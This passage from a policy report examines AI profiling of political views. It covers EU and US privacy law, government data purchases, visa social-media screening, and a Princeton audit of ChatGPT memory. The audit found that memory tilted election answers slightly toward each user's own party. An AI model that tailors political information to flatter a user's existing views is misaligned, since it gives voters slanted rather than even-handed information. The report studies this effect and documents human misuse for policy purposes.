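Publishing such a test could help people who want to profile others. A ranking would show them which model to use, and a detailed method would show them which prompts and data work best. They could also train a profiling system on a public dataset of posts and later political views. Developers have good reason to take this risk seriously. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. The accounts had used ChatGPT to help plan surveillance and profile critics.

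But those users did not need a published benchmark. Keeping results secret also forces buyers to rely on vendors' claims. A police force that believes a weak model can forecast extremism will investigate innocent people, and if the error rate is unknown, neither they nor anyone else outside the force can show that the forecasts are bad. On current evidence, a careful test would probably find only slight skill at forecasting change, which would make such products harder to sell. Lawmakers would need to know if it found strong skill.

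A poor test result would not deter a government that wants to frighten its critics, because inaccurate profiles can also frighten them. Accuracy matters more to buyers who answer to courts, voters or customers.

A team can publish its scores without releasing the method or the data, which carry most of the risk. It could report detection rates, margins of error, baseline comparisons and results by country, and withhold the prompts and individual records. Independent evaluators could check the withheld material under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's influence-campaign test is a partial precedent, because the company published short descriptions of the scenarios along with the scores.

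## What the law says about predicting political views

In the European Union, a prediction of someone's political views is protected data, even if the prediction is wrong. In the United States, most privacy laws give political views no special protection, and government agencies can buy much of the data that a model would use to predict them.

### Guesses under EU data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. Article 9 forbids organizations from collecting, storing, analyzing or sharing personal data that reveals political opinions, health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions are for data used with the person's explicit consent and data the person has clearly made public. Parties may also keep data on their own members, and national laws can allow other uses that serve important public interests.

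In 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in case C-184/20 that data are sensitive if someone can learn a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. Each declaration named the person's spouse or partner, which usually shows the person's sexual orientation. Under this ruling, data "revealing" political views include facts from which somebody could work out a person's vote, as well as statements such as "I vote Green".

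In 2023, the Court ruled on a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over Meta linking Facebook accounts to visits to other websites. It held that the Article 9 ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted to learn it. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it added that an online order for medicine is health data even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes a lawyer who calls this a "broader inference-based rule".

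The German voting models described earlier were less accurate than always guessing the most common outcome, but their predictions would still be protected data if a company ran them on strangers. If protection depended on accuracy, a company could defend itself by showing that its model was inaccurate.

From 2017, Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate the political leanings of the Austrian population from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising. One person, offended at being linked to a party, sued for €1,000. The Austrian courts ordered the company to stop. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must prove actual harm, though it need not be serious.

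The broad reading could require almost every business to get explicit consent, because even a customer's age and address support a weak guess about their politics. The Court has not drawn an exact line. A workable rule would treat ordinary records as sensitive once somebody uses them to estimate politics, or when the link to politics is as obvious as a like on a party's post.

#### Estimates of later views

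The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled on inferences about present facts, which leaves some doubt about whether its judgments also cover forecasts. Under the GDPR's preamble, health data include information about a person's future health, but the preamble has no similar sentence about future political opinions. A company could argue that data cannot reveal an opinion the person does not yet hold.

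That argument is weak for most political forecasts, because they depend largely on the person's current views. A file that gives someone a 90% chance of voting for the same party next year shows which party they support now. A forecast of a switch usually reveals both the current party and the likely next one. The hardest case is a young person with no settled views, because a forecast might reveal little except what people with the same background tend to think.

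The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct errors. These rules are easier to apply to an estimate of someone's present views than to a forecast, because nobody can show today that a forecast for 2030 is wrong. The person could ask the company to record the forecast as a probability and explain how it was calculated.

A separate EU law allows police to use political data only when strictly necessary. EU data law does not cover national security, so national law governs intelligence agencies. *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies*, published by interface, recommends that oversight bodies regularly check why agencies use commercial data and report on the purchases as fully as the law allows.

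### Faces, crime and political advertising

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation. The law exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so the face studies described earlier could still take place.

The AI Act bans inferring political views from biometric data such as faces, but not from Facebook likes or text, even though likes are more informative than faces. Singling out faces is still reasonable because people can stop liking pages but can't easily hide their faces in public, and cameras can record them without their knowledge.

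The second ban covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not apply to AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime. A system that searched a whole population's posts for future attackers would very likely be illegal, but one that helped officers rank existing cases by what the suspects had done might be legal.

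The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, so a police force could add one unimportant fact to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies. It also covers only predictions of crime. A forecast that someone will become an extremist is therefore outside it unless the forecast amounts to predicting an offense, as it might in countries where praising a terrorist group is a crime.

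The EU's Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data from the person and the person separately and explicitly agreed to that use. Even with consent, they may not use profiling based on sensitive data, which includes estimated party preference, so they may not target people by inferred party. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. The targeting rule covers only online ads, so the GDPR alone governs a party that uses inferred preferences to decide which doors to knock on.

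### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU law called the Digital Omnibus. The part that changes the AI Act is now law, but the part that would change the GDPR is still a proposal.

A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus would have overturned the Court's approach to inferred traits. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, special protection would have covered only data that directly reveal a trait, so traits deduced by profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. For example, Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement of support for a party would have remained protected, but visits to a political website would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a research body, pointed out that such visits can indicate which party someone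 supports even if they have never declared it.

The Commission removed this change before publication, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The head of the EU's data protection board was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal instead added an exception for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI. As the Commission drafted it, developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from affecting the system's outputs. The exception would help a company whose training data happened to include political posts, but it would do little for one selling political profiles, because the profiles are themselves sensitive data. Latvia objected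 in March 2026 that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to comments published by the Council of the EU.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the text would treat almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" as lawful by default, on the ground that the company has a legitimate interest. Even if noyb is right, a company would still need one of the exceptions in Article 9 to infer someone's politics, and legitimate interest is not among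 them.

The European Parliament had not agreed a position on this omnibus package by late October, and its members have proposed over 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for late November lists votes on two other omnibus packages but none on this one.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
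| GDPR protection for political opinions, including guesses | In force, unchanged |
| Ban on inferring politics from biometric data | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | In force since February 2025 |
| Limits on targeting online political ads | In force since October 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk AI, including some police systems | Postponed to December 2027 |
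| Removing inferred traits from special protection | Dropped in November 2025 |
| New GDPR exception for sensitive data in AI | Proposed, not law |

The postponement comes from the AI part of the package, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delayed by 16 months the duties for high-risk systems listed in the act. These include systems used in law enforcement, the example given in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and systems meant to influence how people vote. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so both bans still apply.

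### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws treat political opinions differently from EU law. Virginia's privacy law, which many other states copied, requires consent to process sensitive data such as religious beliefs, health diagnoses and sexual orientation, but it does not list political opinions. California's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs and union membership, but it also leaves out political opinions.

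California law gives limited protection to guesses about people. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them. A Californian could find out that a retailer had labeled them a likely Republican. However, most state privacy laws exempt government agencies and information from public records, and many exempt nonprofits. Where the state publishes voters' party registration, a campaign can look up a person's party without inferring anything.

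Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they usually don't deal with directly, link these records. Since August 2026, California has required registered brokers to act on deletion requests that residents submit once through a state website. Elsewhere, people often have to contact each broker separately. In The Markup's *Data brokers face new pressure for hiding opt out pages from Google* (2025), Senator Maggie Hassan criticizes companies for making people search through "byzantine labyrinths" to opt out.

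#### What the government buys

The Fourth Amendment and a 1986 law on electronic communications generally require police to get a warrant or other legal order before a phone or internet company hands over a customer's private data. But the 1986 law does not cover data brokers that have no direct relationship with the customer, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, explains in its *Comment regarding OMB's request for information*. Agencies can therefore buy from brokers some data that they would need a court's permission to demand from a phone company. A presentation published by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), estimates that the federal government spends at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such data.

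FBI Director Kash Patel acknowledged in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data and said the purchases comply with the Constitution and the 1986 law, according to AdExchanger's *The New Data Buyer In Town; The Old Agency Buyer Of AI* (2026). Some purchases can reveal people's beliefs. For example, the Defense Department bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute.

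Intelligence agencies now disclose more about the commercial data they buy than federal law enforcement does. Nextgov's *Spy agencies must craft safeguards for using sensitive commercial data, ODNI says* (2024) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told intelligence agencies in 2024 to adopt safeguards for sensitive purchased data. The office published its first statistics on the purchases in September 2026. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement.

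The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including political speech and association. It makes exceptions when a statute or the person allows the record, or when the record is relevant to authorized law enforcement. An AI's guess about someone's politics, based on their posts, would probably count as a record covered by this rule. But the law enforcement exception is broad, and the act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

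#### AI searches of commercial data

AI makes purchased data more useful because an analyst can ask a question in ordinary language without knowing which of hundreds of tables to search. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool it could use against Americans. According to a letter published by the Colorado Attorney General (2026), agencies used to lack the resources to study data on the scale that companies do, but are now seeking both large datasets and AI tools to mine them.

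On 1 September 2026, Politico reported on demonstrations to Congress in which AI searched commercial databases for traits such as gun ownership, churchgoing and doing yoga. The demonstrations alarmed members of both parties, according to the article's summary, which JamesWNeal (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon. They are strong evidence that AI can find recorded facts quickly, but weaker evidence that it can predict political views, because a membership or a purchase may directly record that someone owns a gun or does yoga. Inferring a party preference from those facts is a separate step, and lifestyle facts usually give weak clues to politics.

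Two bills address parts of the problem. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, passed the House in April 2024 but not the Senate. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would require warrants before agencies search for Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance program. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the program's legal authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but that surveillance can continue until March 2027 under existing court approvals. Congress therefore had less urgency to settle the issue than the lapse suggests.

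#### Screening social media

The government also reads posts itself. Since 2019, the State Department has asked most visa applicants for their social media usernames. In June 2025, it told student visa applicants to make their profiles public so that officers could look for hostility towards American institutions, among other things. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department was using AI to find foreign students who appeared to support the Palestinian militant group Hamas.

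Modern language models are good at judging whether a single post takes a political position, which makes this kind of screening more feasible than forecasting. But hostility to the country is difficult to define, and depending on its instructions, a model could apply that label to criticism of a president, a war or a law. If few applicants hold the views officers are looking for, most of the flags could be wrong. A rejected applicant usually has little chance to challenge the decision and may not know that a post caused it.

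### What chatbots learn about users' politics

People now give political information to chatbots, sometimes without meaning to. ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to tailor its answers, including details the user never asked it to remember. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how this affects the election information it gives. The center's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults, depending on the question, had used AI for election information.

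The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races, and ran the test from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterms. Participants reported their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

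Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing whether memory had been on. Because ChatGPT gives a different answer each time, the researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. They compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers without memory.

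Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to that ordinary gap, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

These effects are small. If memory shifted the slant of answers to Democrats by 0.10 standard deviations in one direction and answers to Republicans by 0.10 in the other, and slant scores were normally distributed, the slant of one answer would distinguish a Republican's account from a Democrat's with an AUC of only about 0.56. This figure measures how much users' politics influenced the answers, and ChatGPT may have had much more information about their politics than its answers showed.

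The audit does not measure how well ChatGPT infers political views. Some participants may have told it their party in an earlier chat. Others may have mentioned a union job or a worry about taxes, and the model may have emphasized those topics without estimating their party. The model would have needed to infer a party from indirect signs only for the remaining participants. A test of inference would ask the model to name each person's party, remove chats in which the person had already stated it, and compare the answers with the survey.

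Even with memory off, the model may still receive a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the true effect of personalization could be larger than the measured one. The participants had agreed to install an extension that sent questions from their accounts, so they may have been more trusting or more politically interested than other users. CITP describes the results as preliminary.

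In the EU, a company that stores a chatbot user's political statements, or infers their party from other chats, needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. In the United States, it is unsettled whether the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 protects chatbot conversations in the same way as emails. Chat histories deserve more attention from lawmakers than browsing records because they may show that someone's views are starting to shift.

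### Choosing what to restrict

Lawmakers can restrict what data organizations collect, what they infer from it, how they use those inferences, or what errors they are allowed to make. The evidence supports some of these options more than others.

The strongest case for limiting data collection does not depend on predicting politics. A man who shot two Minnesota lawmakers and their spouses in June 2025, killing two people, had used people-search websites, according to Biometric Update's *There's a national reckoning in the US on data brokers*. He needed only accurate addresses, not a model's predictions. Collection limits would protect people unevenly against political prediction. Browsing records added little to basic demographics in the German tests, so restricting them would barely reduce forecasters' accuracy. Public posts and likes are far more revealing, and people publish them on purpose.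 Limits would hinder honest users of the data only modestly, since asking people about their plans was at least as useful as millions of official records in the Dutch birth contest.

Even strict rules on data collection can fail in practice. Bach and colleagues cite research showing that the GDPR reduced tracking by outside companies, but that large advertisers' tracking remained ubiquitous. They also cite estimates that a few companies could reconstruct 62% to 73% of a typical user's browsing history.

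The main advantage of the EU's ban on inference is that it applies whatever data someone starts with. The ban is much harder to enforce now that general-purpose models can infer politics from text without special training. A regulator who inspects a company may find no stored label, only a slight change in which facts a chatbot mentions. An advertiser can also target people who like hunting and country music without ever recording anyone as Republican. In the United States, a broad ban would also face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that restrictions on selling and using data can violate free speech.

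Restricting uses fits the evidence best, because the harm a weak score does depends on the decision based on it. A party that sends a leaflet to the wrong voter wastes postage, but a government that refuses a visa, opens an investigation or dismisses an employee because of a guess harms someone who may never learn why. This harm occurs whether or not the model judged the person's politics correctly. Limits on use only work if outsiders can find out what an organization does with its data, so they would have to come with public reporting on police purchases.

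Legal duties to label people's political views accurately could do harm if they were the only protection. A company could meet a higher standard by collecting more private data, and a persecuted dissident is worse off when the government's model is right. To correct a mistake, someone wrongly labeled a far-right supporter also has to reveal their real views, which the law protects. Letting people delete a label without giving a reason avoids this.

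A legal duty that requires only high accuracy would be easy to meet when the group being predicted is rare, because a system that never flags anyone would be right about nearly everyone. For any official use the law still allows, the agency should have to publish the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged and how the system compares with a simple baseline, and prove both before buying the system.
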